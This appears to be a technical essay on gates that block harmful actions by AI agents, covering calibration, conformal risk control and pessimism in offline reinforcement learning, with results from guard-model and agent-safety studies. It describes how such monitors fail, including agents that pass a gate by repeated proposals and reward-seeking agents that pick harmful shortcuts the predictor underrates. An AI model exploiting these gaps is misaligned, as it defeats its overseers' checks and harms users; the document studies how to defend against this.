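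Calibrated estimates may stop being calibrated when they are used for selection, even though calibration also starts from the estimate and looks at the outcomes. A calibration test usually considers each estimate separately, while selection compares many. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model that checks other models' answers. Among single answers to which the checker gave 80–90% confidence, 92% were right. Among answers chosen as the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, only 78% of those in the same range were right, so the error rate rose from 8% to 22%.

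After recalibration on single answers, confidence in the selected answers was still too high in 111 of 113 combinations of models. If most candidates score badly, the question is probably hard, and the winner deserves less trust than its own score suggests. Zhuang and colleagues then fitted the calibration to the selected answers, using information about the selection, and brought average confidence to within 2.7 percentage points of accuracy across 184 settings. A gate could also account for selection by recording how many versions of a plan the agent has already submitted.

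A posterior mean also depends on its prior. Suppose 200 new tools each fail 20% of the time, but the predictor treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After ten trials without a failure, its estimate for a tool is 1/12, or 8.3%. About 21 of the 200 tools will get that far by luck, and a gate with a 10% threshold will allow them all. A prior based on experience with similar tools would have kept the estimates near 20%. (If none of the theories that the predictor considers is true, no prior over them can be right.)

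An upper bound does better in this case. For a 95% upper bound on a tool's failure rate to fall below 10%, the tool needs 29 trials in a row without a failure. A tool that fails 20% of the time does this about once in 650 attempts. But if the agent searches over 200 such tools, there is still about a one in four chance that at least one passes, because the 95% applies to each tool separately.

Even a predictor with a correct prior can underestimate harm when an agent's choice depends on something the predictor doesn't take into account. Suppose it gives two cleanup scripts the same 1% chance of harm because it doesn't check whether they make a backup. One skips the backup and finishes sooner, so an agent that searches for high reward will choose it, even though the agent has never had access to a harm estimate. Where harmful shortcuts increase reward, the actions with high reward and low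 estimated harm will include many whose harm was underestimated. A margin large enough to block the faster script would also block the safe one, but a predictor that checks for the backup can distinguish them.

### Harm too rare to count

Mistakes about common harms eventually show up in the record, but mistakes about the rarest ones may not. If an action has done no harm in n independent trials, the highest harm probability consistent with this at 95% confidence is the p that solves

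(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 harmless trials, the bound is 0.3%, much tighter than the 4.7% margin that the general formula 1.48/√n would add. But supporting a claim that the risk of harm is at most one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. An agent that takes 10,000 comparable actions a day would need 300 days to complete them. A single harmful outcome would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

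An ordinary calibration test is unlikely to detect that an estimate of a rare harm is too low. Suppose a predictor gives each action in a class a one in a million chance of harm, but the true chance is ten times higher, at one in 100,000. In a test of 10,000 of these actions, there is a 90% chance that none does harm, in which case the results would not reveal the error.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, have the same problem. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to address it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior, a description of how plausible each possible failure rate was before testing. In the conservative version, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that evidence supports, then uses whichever prior fits those parts and gives the most pessimistic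 prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this method.

Suppose a team is 90% sure, from the way it built a sandbox, that scripts inside it can do no harm at all. It makes no claim about the other 10%. If that 10% were on a high harm rate x, the harmless runs would have made it implausible, and if it were on a tiny one, it would hardly matter. The least favourable choice is a rate of about 1/n, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough to have stayed hidden for n runs. The chance that the next run does harm is

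0.1x(1 − x)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)ⁿ)

and its maximum over x is about 0.039/n. After 1,000 harmless runs, the worst-case estimate is about one in 25,000. To get it down to one in a million takes about 39,000 runs. That is far fewer than three million, partly because this figure is the chance of harm on the next run, averaged over the team's beliefs, while 3/n is an upper bound on the harm rate itself. The result also depends heavily on the 90%. If the team were only 50% sure of the sandbox, it would need about 280,000 runs.

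A single harmful run proves that the sandbox has a fault. Since the team has made no claim about how bad a fault could be, the worst-case estimate jumps to 100%, and no number of harmless runs will then lower it. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is not excessively cautious, because it shows which claims the evidence cannot support. To get a more useful estimate, the team would need evidence that even a faulty sandbox rarely does harm.

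Caution can require much more testing even when the prior contains more information. Salako and Muhammad considered software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands without failure. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure were enough. When they kept only this prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate, the requirement rose to 46,861.

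After an incident, a team might fix the fault and restart the count. Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the old record, count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. The total number of demands required then rises from 4,602 to 9,229 with the full prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the partial one.

All these figures assume independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to tests that may not be independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. An agent's runs are often correlated. For example, a thousand runs of one cleanup script on nearly identical servers provide little evidence about a server with a different layout.

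The case for pessimism is stronger here than with hidden groups or repeated attempts, because we may never see the outcomes needed to correct the estimate. But lowering the worst-case estimate to a usable level requires evidence about how the system works, such as a tested backup or a sandbox with no network access.

### How well calibrated are real predictors?

So far we have assumed that the predictor is calibrated on its test data, but many real predictors are not. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. On users' prompts, the best-calibrated model, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and its gap on individual benchmarks ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points. On models' responses, the best-calibrated model was MD-Judge, with an average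 gap of 11.4 points.

Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with 90–100% confidence. Calibration was worse on prompts designed to get around safety training. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on these prompts, but its calibration gap was 34.9 points. Its probabilities would have been a poor basis for a threshold, even though its verdicts were usually right.

Results from 2026 are mixed. The smallest average gap among the guard models in *Safety Reconstructed* was almost nine points. Qwen3Guard was much more prone than LLaDA-Guard to errors with over 90% confidence. When the verdict is "safe", these are the most dangerous errors. *CorrectGuard* tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. On 13 datasets unlike their training data, the best combination still had a gap of 20.6 points.

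Models built to output probabilities do better. Zhuang and colleagues tested their models on 7,800 generated decisions, such as whether a tool call is valid or a policy permits a request. The versions that can reason before answering had gaps of 2.4 to 5.2 points. Three competing models, all overconfident, had gaps of 8.9, 13.8 and 19.3 points.

A small average gap between estimated and actual risk can still hide a dangerous error. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for instructions planted by attackers, cites the argument that a low average gap puts no limit on the eventual risk, because the average doesn't show where on the scale the errors fall. For a gate with a 1% threshold, an estimate of 0.5% that should be 5% matters more than one of 60% that should be 80%, because only the first error changes the gate's decision.

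A threshold that works on one dataset can also fail on another. According to *Beyond AUROC* (2026), developers usually set a detector's threshold on harmless prompts to keep the false-block rate below a chosen limit. Real users write differently from the people who compile those prompts, so the same threshold can produce a very different false-block rate in use.

A pessimistic margin is a poor remedy for overconfidence, because overconfident estimates are too low near 0% and too high near 100%. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, an estimate of 1% rises to 9% and one of 99% falls to 91%. Multiplying by nine would fix the 1% estimate but make the 99% estimate worse. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped with models' responses, but fitting the constant requires labelled examples that resemble the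 cases the gate will handle. When attackers keep changing their methods, such examples are always out of date, and a margin may be the only protection until new ones are available.

Better training data can also improve the estimates. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that estimates the risk of an answer while a model is still writing it. For each partly written answer, the guardrail was trained to predict a probability, calculated as the share of many sampled continuations that turned out unsafe. Most guard models learn only from the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

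Of these studies, *Look Before You Restore* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a gate for an agent's actions. It describes an agent that repairs damaged photos with 33 tools. Before the agent runs a tool, a model predicts the probability that the tool will make the image measurably worse. The team divided its data into five splits and looked in each for a threshold that met a target of 25% harm among the allowed actions. Four splits gave thresholds of 0.46, 0.50, 0.59 and 0.66, and no threshold qualified in the fifth.

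Each split had only 215 to 229 actions for setting the threshold, so more data might have made the results steadier. But the model also underestimated the risk of the actions it rated safest, about 30% of which did harm. Multiplying every estimate by the same number would still leave those actions with the lowest estimates, so a gate would have to allow them first or block everything.

Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for predicted harm from the score the agent uses to rank its tools. In a test on 160 damaged images, the share of harmful choices rose from 15.6% to 18.8%. The difference is only five images, but the result gives no evidence that extra caution made up for a poor estimate. They advise using the harm probabilities to rank actions and describe their thresholds as empirical references that carry no guarantee. A guarantee with estimates this unreliable would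 need a method that works even when the score is not calibrated.

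## Can a gate keep the rate of harm under a limit without trusting its estimates?

A team that distrusts its predictor can still set a threshold if it knows which past actions did harm. It can count how many of those actions each threshold would have let through, then choose one that keeps the number low. Conformal risk control, an extension of the conformal methods that build prediction sets, turns this idea into a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that it works with any predictor, as long as the loss has an upper limit and never rises when the system becomes more cautious.

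### Setting the threshold by counting

The team needs a score for every proposed action, with higher scores for actions that look riskier. The score can come from any model and need not be a probability. The team also needs n past actions that were not used in training the model, each labeled as harmful or harmless. Somebody must have run or judged these actions without the gate, because otherwise the ones it blocks would have no labels.

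At a given threshold, the loss on an action is 1 if the action is harmful and the gate would allow it, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0, so the total loss only rises as the gate loosens. The team picks the highest threshold for which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit on the rate of harm. If no threshold passes, the gate blocks everything.

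With a limit of 1% and 999 labelled actions, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. With 99 labelled actions, it can't let through any. With 98, even letting through none gives 1/99, or 1.01%, so the gate has to block everything. With a limit of one in a million, the gate would need 999,999 labelled actions before it could allow anything.

A 1% limit would permit at most 99 harmful passes in the invented record of 10,000 actions. Allowing every action rated 2% or lower lets 60 harmful ones through, and also allowing the 900 actions rated 10% would bring the total to 150. The gate therefore blocks the actions rated 10% and 50%, and allows the branch deletion.

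### Why the promise holds

Suppose the labelled actions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Then, by the theorem, the chance that the next action is both harmful and allowed is at most α, however bad the predictor is.

The proof compares the real gate with an imaginary one, whose threshold is set knowing whether the new action is harmful. The imaginary gate uses the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 actions is at most α. The real gate's threshold is set without knowing the new action's loss, so its formula adds 1 instead, the highest that loss could be. Any threshold that passes the real test therefore also passes the imaginary one, so the real gate is never looser than the imaginary gate. Since the loss never falls as a gate loosens, the new action's loss under the real gate is no greater than under the imaginary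 one.

The imaginary threshold depends on what is in the bag but not on the order. Given the bag, the new action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is the average over the bag, which is at most α. The real gate's expected loss is no higher, so it is also at most α.

The method also wastes little of the limit. If the labelled actions are independent and their scores don't tie, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least

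α − 2B / (n + 1)

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. (This can be true only where harm would exceed the limit without a gate.) With 999 labelled actions and a 1% limit, harm averages between 0.8% and 1%. With 99, the lower bound is below zero and therefore useless. Ties can leave more of the limit unused. In the invented record, whole groups share a score, and the gate stops at 0.6%.

### Calibration, pessimism or neither

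The method uses only the order of the scores. If the designers multiplied every estimate in the invented record by five, the threshold would rise by the same factor and the gate would allow the same 9,000 actions. The result would also be the same if the predictor labelled the four groups A, B, C and D instead of giving numbers. Calibrating the estimates therefore doesn't affect the guarantee, and adding a uniform pessimistic margin has no effect because the threshold shifts to match.

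The method is slightly pessimistic because it adds 1 to the total loss. With 99 labelled actions, this uses up the whole of a 1% limit, but with 9,999 it uses only a hundredth of it. The rest of the caution is in α, which the team chooses openly. The method sets the threshold when nobody knows how reliable the estimates are, so it is neither calibration nor pessimism in the sense of the dispute over harm estimates.

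The gate's guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, but a good one lets more work through. With a 1% limit, the gate blocks all 10,000 actions if its predictor always returns 2%, but only 1,000 with the better predictor. A pessimistic bound ranks unfamiliar actions as riskier, which lets more useful work through if those actions really are more harmful, and less if they aren't.

### What the limit counts

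The guarantee covers harm as a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks. If only 0.5% of an agent's proposals are harmful, a 1% limit lets everything through, because harm would stay below the limit even without a gate.

Harmless work can also dilute the rate. If the agent in the invented record read another 20,000 files without causing harm, its 200 harmful actions would make up 0.67% of the total. The 1% limit that had blocked the actions rated 50% would now allow them, although they would be no safer.

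A team can avoid this by limiting the miss rate instead. It applies the same formula to harmful actions alone, so n is the number of harmful examples and extra file reads make no difference. Keeping the miss rate to 5% takes at least 19 harmful examples, and keeping it to 1% takes at least 99. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, finding 99 harmful examples means labelling about 20,000 actions.

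The guarantee also holds only on average, over both new actions and the labelled actions the team happened to collect. Suppose a team with 999 labelled actions sets its threshold just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful ones, which is the loosest threshold a 1% limit permits. Because the labelled sample varies by chance, about 46% of gates set this way would have a harm rate above 1%, and one in 20 would have a rate above 1.57%.

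An average over all actions is even less informative about a particular kind of action. A 1% limit would have allowed all ten of the unusual actions described earlier, half of which did harm, because the overall rate of harm was only 0.6%.

### Limits on steps, episodes and whole runs

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian scores the proposed action from 0 to 1, given the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. If the score is above the threshold, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider or abort.

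Training inflated the Guardian's scores, because about half of its examples were harmful and errors on those were weighted more heavily. A high threshold made up for this. With a 5% limit it was 0.952, so a step could score 0.95 and still run. On 1,075 held-out steps, the agent executed 90% of its proposals, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. When Feng and colleagues removed the safeguard that stops text on the screen from overriding the user's goal, the scores became less reliable. The threshold dropped to 0.378, and the rate of harm was 4.19%, still within the limit.

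One test exceeded the limit. It compared two versions of the Diagnostician, with the threshold again at 0.952, and 5.67% of steps were harmful and executed. The agent ran 93% of its steps in this test instead of 90%, so the Diagnostician may have released some steps that the threshold had blocked, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

The paper describes a 1% limit as a promise about the actions that the agent executes by itself, but its formula measures harm as a share of all proposed actions. Its benchmark has 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, harmful steps that ran made up 4.37% of all proposed steps and 5.34% of the steps that ran. A 5% limit would therefore have been met under the formula but exceeded if only the steps that ran were counted.

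The lost work varied a great deal from test to test. The gate called the Diagnostician on 19% of steps in harmful tasks and 0.4% of steps in harmless ones. On 20 everyday tasks from another suite, the agent completed eight with the gate and six without it. But on a third suite, MobileRisk, the gate flagged 54% of safe cases and missed 24% of unsafe ones. A conformal limit also applies only to harm that the labels record, and the labels on the paper's own benchmark are lenient. A language model judged the steps, with instructions to count doubtful cases as harmless for two of the three kinds of harm.

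A limit on the rate of harm per step can hide the risk of a whole task. If every task takes 20 steps and one task in five contains one harmful step, only 1% of steps do harm, but 20% of tasks do. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the rate of harm per episode, which is a complete run of an agent on a task. Its gate stops the agent at the first proposal that scores above the threshold. A ledger records whether any harm from a fixed list happened before that point, and an episode with harm counts as one loss however many steps it took. The steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way, since only the episodes have to be exchangeable.

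Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded AgentDojo episodes from each of two language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They set the threshold on half of the episodes and tested it on the other half, using 200 random splits. For comparison, they also put a 5% limit on the rate of harm per step. With Qwen2.5, this rate was 2.7%, well within the limit, but 13.3% of episodes contained harm, as many as with no gate.

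The limits on episodes held on average, but the agents finished far fewer tasks. The table gives the results for a scorer given the proposal and a random selection of earlier records. G-CARB instead selects records that connect private data to the proposed action, and its results were almost the same.

| Limit on episodes with harm | Qwen2.5: episodes with harm | Qwen2.5: tasks completed | Qwen3: episodes with harm | Qwen3: tasks completed |
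|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 16.8% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 26.1% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |

With a 20% limit, the gate never stopped the Qwen2.5 agent, because only 13.3% of its episodes contained harm even without the gate. With a 5% limit, the same agent completed 17% of its tasks instead of 44%, and the Qwen3 agent completed almost none. The scorer was a simple weighted checklist, so a better one might have let the agents complete more tasks. In examples built to contain harmless near-misses, the gate stopped none of the harmless runs when G-CARB selected the records, compared with two-thirds when the records were selected at random.

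Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also treat a whole run as one case. They combine the risk scores of its steps into

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

so that a single bad step is enough to make the run look risky. The loss is 1 if the gate accepts a run in which any step failed, for instance because a search found the wrong passage.

In their live test, an agent looked up passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. Exchangeability failed halfway through, when the searches and the tool tasks became harder. Under an 8% limit, the plain version of the method then accepted failed runs in 22.9% of tasks. A version that gave more weight to similar past runs, and became stricter when there were few of them, cut this to 5.5%. But it intervened in 86.4% of the harder tasks. The final answer was wrong in 90% of the harder tasks, so there were few good runs to interrupt.

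The theorem for such changes adds a term for how much the new runs differ from the old ones. In another test, the median estimate of the resulting margin was 67.5 percentage points, far too wide to support an 8% limit. The observed rate of harm was only 0.3%, because the gate intervened in 97.7% of runs.

### Checking before blocking

A gate that can investigate loses less work. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies conformal calibration to explanations of the situation instead of to actions. Its gate lists the possible explanations, scores each by how badly it fits the evidence, and keeps those that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold from past cases so that the true explanation stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α. The gate allows an action only if it is safe under every explanation in the set.

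For the branch deletion, both theories about the branches might stay in the set. The gate would then hold the deletion and look for a cheap check, such as reading the access log, that could rule one of them out. This is a pessimistic rule, since one alarming explanation is enough to block an action, but calibration decides which explanations count. (Planning for the worst case in such a set is also the best policy for an agent that wants a guaranteed result, as Simeone's proof showed.)

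An unsafe action can get through only if the true explanation is missing from the set, which has a probability of at most α. But the gate may never have listed the true explanation. If the chance of that is β, the bound becomes

β + (1 − β)α

If α is 5% and β is 20%, this is 24%. More calibration data would not reduce β, because the problem is in the list.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the gate in a simulator with a 5% limit. An agent that acted on the best-fitting explanation took an unsafe action in 41.2% of episodes. With the gate but no checks, the agent took an unsafe action in only 2.5% of episodes, but gave up on 52.8%. With up to two checks allowed, 2.6% of episodes ended in an unsafe action and the other 97.4% in success, and the agent used about one check for every two episodes. The simulator always included the true explanation in the list, so β was zero, which no real agent can count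 on.

### When loosening the gate lowers the measured harm

The proof works only if the loss never falls as the gate loosens, and some sensible losses do fall. One is the share of allowed actions that do harm. Suppose a gate allows 100 actions, of which five are harmful. If a looser threshold allows another 100, of which one is harmful, that share falls from 5% to 3%. The loss can also fall where blocking an action does damage, as it might for the agent halfway through moving a database.

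Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the loss under the ordinary formula can then exceed its limit by almost any amount. Suppose the limit is 10% and a gate has 50 settings, each with a true loss of 15%. With 99 labelled cases, any one setting has a 6% chance of passing the test by luck. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes, and the formula picks it.

One repair is to replace each action's loss at a given setting with its worst value at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but if the aim is to limit the share of allowed actions that do harm, the gate then blocks everything.

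In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show that with m candidate settings and n independent cases, the average loss exceeds the limit by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 settings, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases, 1.8 with 10,000 and 0.6 with 100,000. A team can subtract this maximum excess from its limit in advance, but with a 1% limit it would need about 32,000 cases before the excess was smaller than the limit. If the loss can only rise as the gate loosens, 99 cases are enough for a 1% limit.

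*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a tighter result when the threshold is stable, meaning that removing one labelled case hardly changes it. When the goal is to limit the share of allowed actions that do harm, the loss is α for a blocked action, 0 for an allowed harmless one and 1 for an allowed harmful one. The average loss is at most α exactly when the harmful share of allowed actions is at most α.

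The average can exceed α by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

To find K, the team removes each labelled case in turn, counts how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of scores, and takes the largest move, averaged over possible sets of labelled cases. With a 5% limit, 999 cases and K equal to 3, the excess is at most 0.57 percentage points. If the gate allows only half of all actions, the excess can add as much as 1.14 points to the share of allowed actions that do harm. K tends to be small when the predictor ranks actions well, so the quality of the scores affects both this guarantee and the amount of lost work.

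### When the agent's own behaviour changes

Exchangeability also fails when a team retrains its agent, because the new version proposes different actions from those in the record. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the team knows more about this change than about most others, because it can calculate how likely each version of the agent is to take an action, even if it doesn't know what the action will do.

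Their method starts from a safe policy, such as an older version of the agent whose rate of harm is already at most α, and limits how far the new version may depart from it:

constrained probability ∝ min(new probability, β × safe probability)

A tiny β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy without restriction.

Suppose the old agent deletes branches in 2% of cleanups and archives them in the rest, while the new agent deletes them in 60%. If 10% of deletions do harm and archiving never does, the old agent does harm in 0.2% of cleanups and the new one in 6%. With β at 5, the new agent deletes branches in 20% of cleanups and does harm in 2%. With β at 2.2, it deletes them in about 10% and does harm in about 1%.

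The team doesn't know that deletions do harm 10% of the time, so it must find β from the old agent's record. It gives each past action more weight if the constrained agent would take it more often, adds a worst-case loss for the next action, and raises β from the safe end until the weighted average would exceed α. If the team instead chose the most ambitious version that looks safe, it would favour versions whose risk the data understate, just as an agent that searches for high reward tends to find actions whose harm the predictor has underestimated.

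Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when one past case replaces another. This second term can be large compared with a strict limit. If α is 1%, B is 1 and β changes by just 1% on average, the bound nearly doubles, to 1.99%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

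In three experiments where a model chose its own training examples, the method kept violations at the 20% limit, and in some cases the model predicted better than it did without the limit. In a fourth experiment, a small language model designed sequences of symbols, a stand-in for designing proteins. Without control, over 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules for a valid sequence. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, because the model wasted fewer trials. But a wasted trial is a mild harm, and success with limits of 20% or 60% is weak evidence that the method would keep harm under a limit of 1%.

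Searching from the safe end also works for some losses that can fall as a system loosens. Prinster and colleagues used it to limit the share of false claims in medical answers and kept at least as many true claims as older methods did.

The method does not help if the tasks themselves change, because it corrects only for the agent's own behaviour. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) also points out that calibration does not secure a gate against an adversary.

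### Tightening after each harm

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without exchangeability by adjusting the system as it runs. For a gate, the rule after each step is

new threshold = old threshold + η(α − loss)

where the loss is 1 if the gate allowed a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 1% and η at 0.05, each harm lowers the threshold by 0.0495 and every other step raises it by 0.0005. It therefore takes 99 steps without harm to undo the effect of one harm.

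The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. After T steps with H harms, the threshold has moved by η(αT − H). If scores run from 0 to 1, a threshold below zero blocks everything, so no further harm can occur and the threshold can never fall below −η. This gives

H < αT + (starting threshold)/η + 1

With a starting threshold of 0.05, there are fewer than 102 harms in 10,000 steps, even if the predictor is useless, the tasks change or the agent learns from experience. A bad predictor makes the gate block more actions.

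The bound limits the total harm but allows harms to happen close together. After about 1,900 steps without harm, the threshold in this example has risen from 0.05 to 1 and the gate allows everything. If the agent then starts to propose harmful actions that the predictor scores at zero, 21 of them get through in a row before the gate closes. A smaller η makes each adjustment smaller but lets more harmful actions through before the gate closes. The rule also depends on each harm being reported promptly. If nobody notices a missing branch until a colleague returns from leave three weeks later, the gate will have kept loosening in the meantime.

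This is a reasonable way to run a gate when each harm is small and repairable, such as deleting a branch that has a backup or sending a job to the wrong queue. It doesn't suit irreversible harm, such as deleting a production database, because the gate tightens its threshold only after harm has happened.

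## What does reinforcement learning from fixed data show about pessimism?

When harm is irreversible, a gate has to work from past records, because learning from its own mistakes would do too much damage. Offline reinforcement learning has the same restriction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. In the offline version, the agent can't try anything and must learn a policy from a fixed record of what somebody else did and what followed, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. Since about 2020, researchers have argued over whether the policy should be pessimistic about actions that the record barely covers.

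### The lucky action

Suppose a record covers eleven ways to clean up a server. Administrators used one of them 1,000 times, and it worked 80% of the time. They used each of the other ten once, and each of these has a true success rate of 50%. The chance that at least one of the ten worked on its only try is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Any that worked has an observed success rate of 100%, so a policy that picks the highest observed rate will almost certainly choose one of the ten and then fail half the time.

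This is the same selection effect that lets an agent past a gate after many proposals, but uneven data makes it worse. The methods with the fewest tries have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to be ranked best. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary society where good deeds usually lead to good outcomes, but some people behave badly and end up well. A robot that learned from only a few of these people's lives could conclude that bad behaviour leads to good outcomes.

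The pessimistic remedy ranks methods by a lower confidence bound, which is the observed rate minus a margin that shrinks with more tries. A standard inequality gives a margin of about 1.74/√n for a method tried n times, if the margins must cover all eleven methods at once with 95% confidence.

| Method | Tries | Observed success | Lower bound | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 1,000 | 80% | 74.5% | 80% |
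| Lucky | 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The established method now ranks first, which a uniform margin could not have achieved. But as with upper bounds on harm, a better method can rank below a worse one because its record is short, just as the archiving tool ranked below the usual delete command.

A Bayesian best guess also avoids this mistake. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, one success in one try gives an expected rate of 67%, and 800 successes in 1,000 tries give just under 80%. The example is therefore evidence against using raw averages, but not against every estimate meant to be accurate.

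### Planning with a penalty

Most jobs take several steps, and an error about a late step can mislead the choice of an early one. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the lower bound to such jobs with a method called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backwards. For each action in each situation, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows, and then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

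cautious value = estimated value − penalty

The policy takes the action with the highest cautious value, and that value feeds into the estimates for the step before. The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for every situation, action and step at once, with some high probability such as 95%. When this holds,

shortfall ≤ 2 × (expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path)

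where the shortfall is the expected reward that the learned policy loses compared with the best possible one.

The proof is short when there is only one step. The chosen action's true value is at least its cautious value, which is at least the best action's cautious value because the rule picks the action with the highest cautious value. The best action's cautious value is at most two penalties below its true value, because the estimate may be too low by up to one penalty and the rule subtracts another. So the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most twice the best action's penalty.

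For the server, the penalty on the established method is 5.5 points. If that method is the best, the shortfall is at most 11 points, however little anyone knows about the other ten methods, because their huge penalties don't enter the calculation.

The same is true of longer jobs. Suppose the best procedure is to list the branches, read the access log and archive whatever nobody uses, and the record has 1,000 examples of each step. It then doesn't matter that the record has hardly any examples of renaming branches or restarting the server, because the penalty stops the policy from choosing one of those actions on the strength of a lucky result. The learned policy can even outperform the administrators who made the record, if they usually deleted branches carelessly but carried out each step of the best procedure often enough to estimate its value.

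Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can do when rewards and the chances of reaching each new situation are linear in known features. For any method, there is such a problem, with a dataset, where the ratio of the shortfall to the uncertainty summed along the best path is on average at least some fixed constant. Their own bound for pessimism matches this limit up to constants and a factor that grows with the number of features and steps, so by this standard pessimism is close to the best possible.

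A valid penalty is hard to find. Formulas for it exist when a method uses counts or linear models, but not when it uses neural networks. Deng and colleagues blame earlier failures of pessimism on poor estimates of uncertainty. Their method trains several networks and uses the disagreement between them as the penalty. It also makes the policy imitate the recorded actions at first, so that the networks can learn about those actions before the policy moves away from them.

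### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to train a pessimistic network without measuring its uncertainty. A Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking an action in a given situation. A network can produce a Q-value for any action, including one that doesn't appear in the recorded data. If that value is too high, the policy shifts towards the action and the error spreads to the values of earlier steps. An offline agent can't discover the mistake by trying the action.

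Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × (average value of the actions the policy favours − average value of the recorded actions)

This lowers the values of actions that the policy is likely to choose and raises the values of actions in the record. The two effects cancel where the policy chooses actions as often as they appear in the record. An action that the policy is likely to choose but that rarely appears in the record loses value, as it would under a penalty for uncertainty.

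Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average value the network gives to the policy's actions in a recorded situation is no higher than the true average. The network may still overrate individual actions. The required α falls as data accumulates.

They tested the method on simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The benefit was greatest when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. On data from both random and expert policies for a one-legged hopping robot, conservative Q-learning scored 110.5 and the best competing method scored 11.1. When the data came from a single mediocre policy, conservative Q-learning had little or no advantage. On one such dataset, for a running robot, it scored 44.4 and the best competitor scored 45.5.

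### Three rules with the same worst case

These results made pessimism look like the right principle for fixed data. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged that view by examining the simplest version of the problem, which is to pick one action from a record of how each performed. They compared rules that score each action by

observed average + a/√n

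and pick the highest score. A negative a gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule, which trusts the observed average, and a positive a gives an optimistic rule that favours actions with few tries.

As long as a is not too far from zero, each of these rules is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller worst-case shortfall. The worst case depends mainly on the action with the fewest tries, and no method can determine from the data whether that action is the best or the worst.

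Reversing the success rates in the server example shows why pessimism has no advantage here. The established method now works 50% of the time, and each of the other ten works 80%. The table shows how often the chosen method works, ignoring the tiny chance that none of the ten succeeded on its only try.

| Rule | Established 80%, others 50% | Established 50%, others 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest observed rate | 50% | 80% |
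| Highest lower bound | 80% | 50% |
| Highest posterior average | 80% | 80% |

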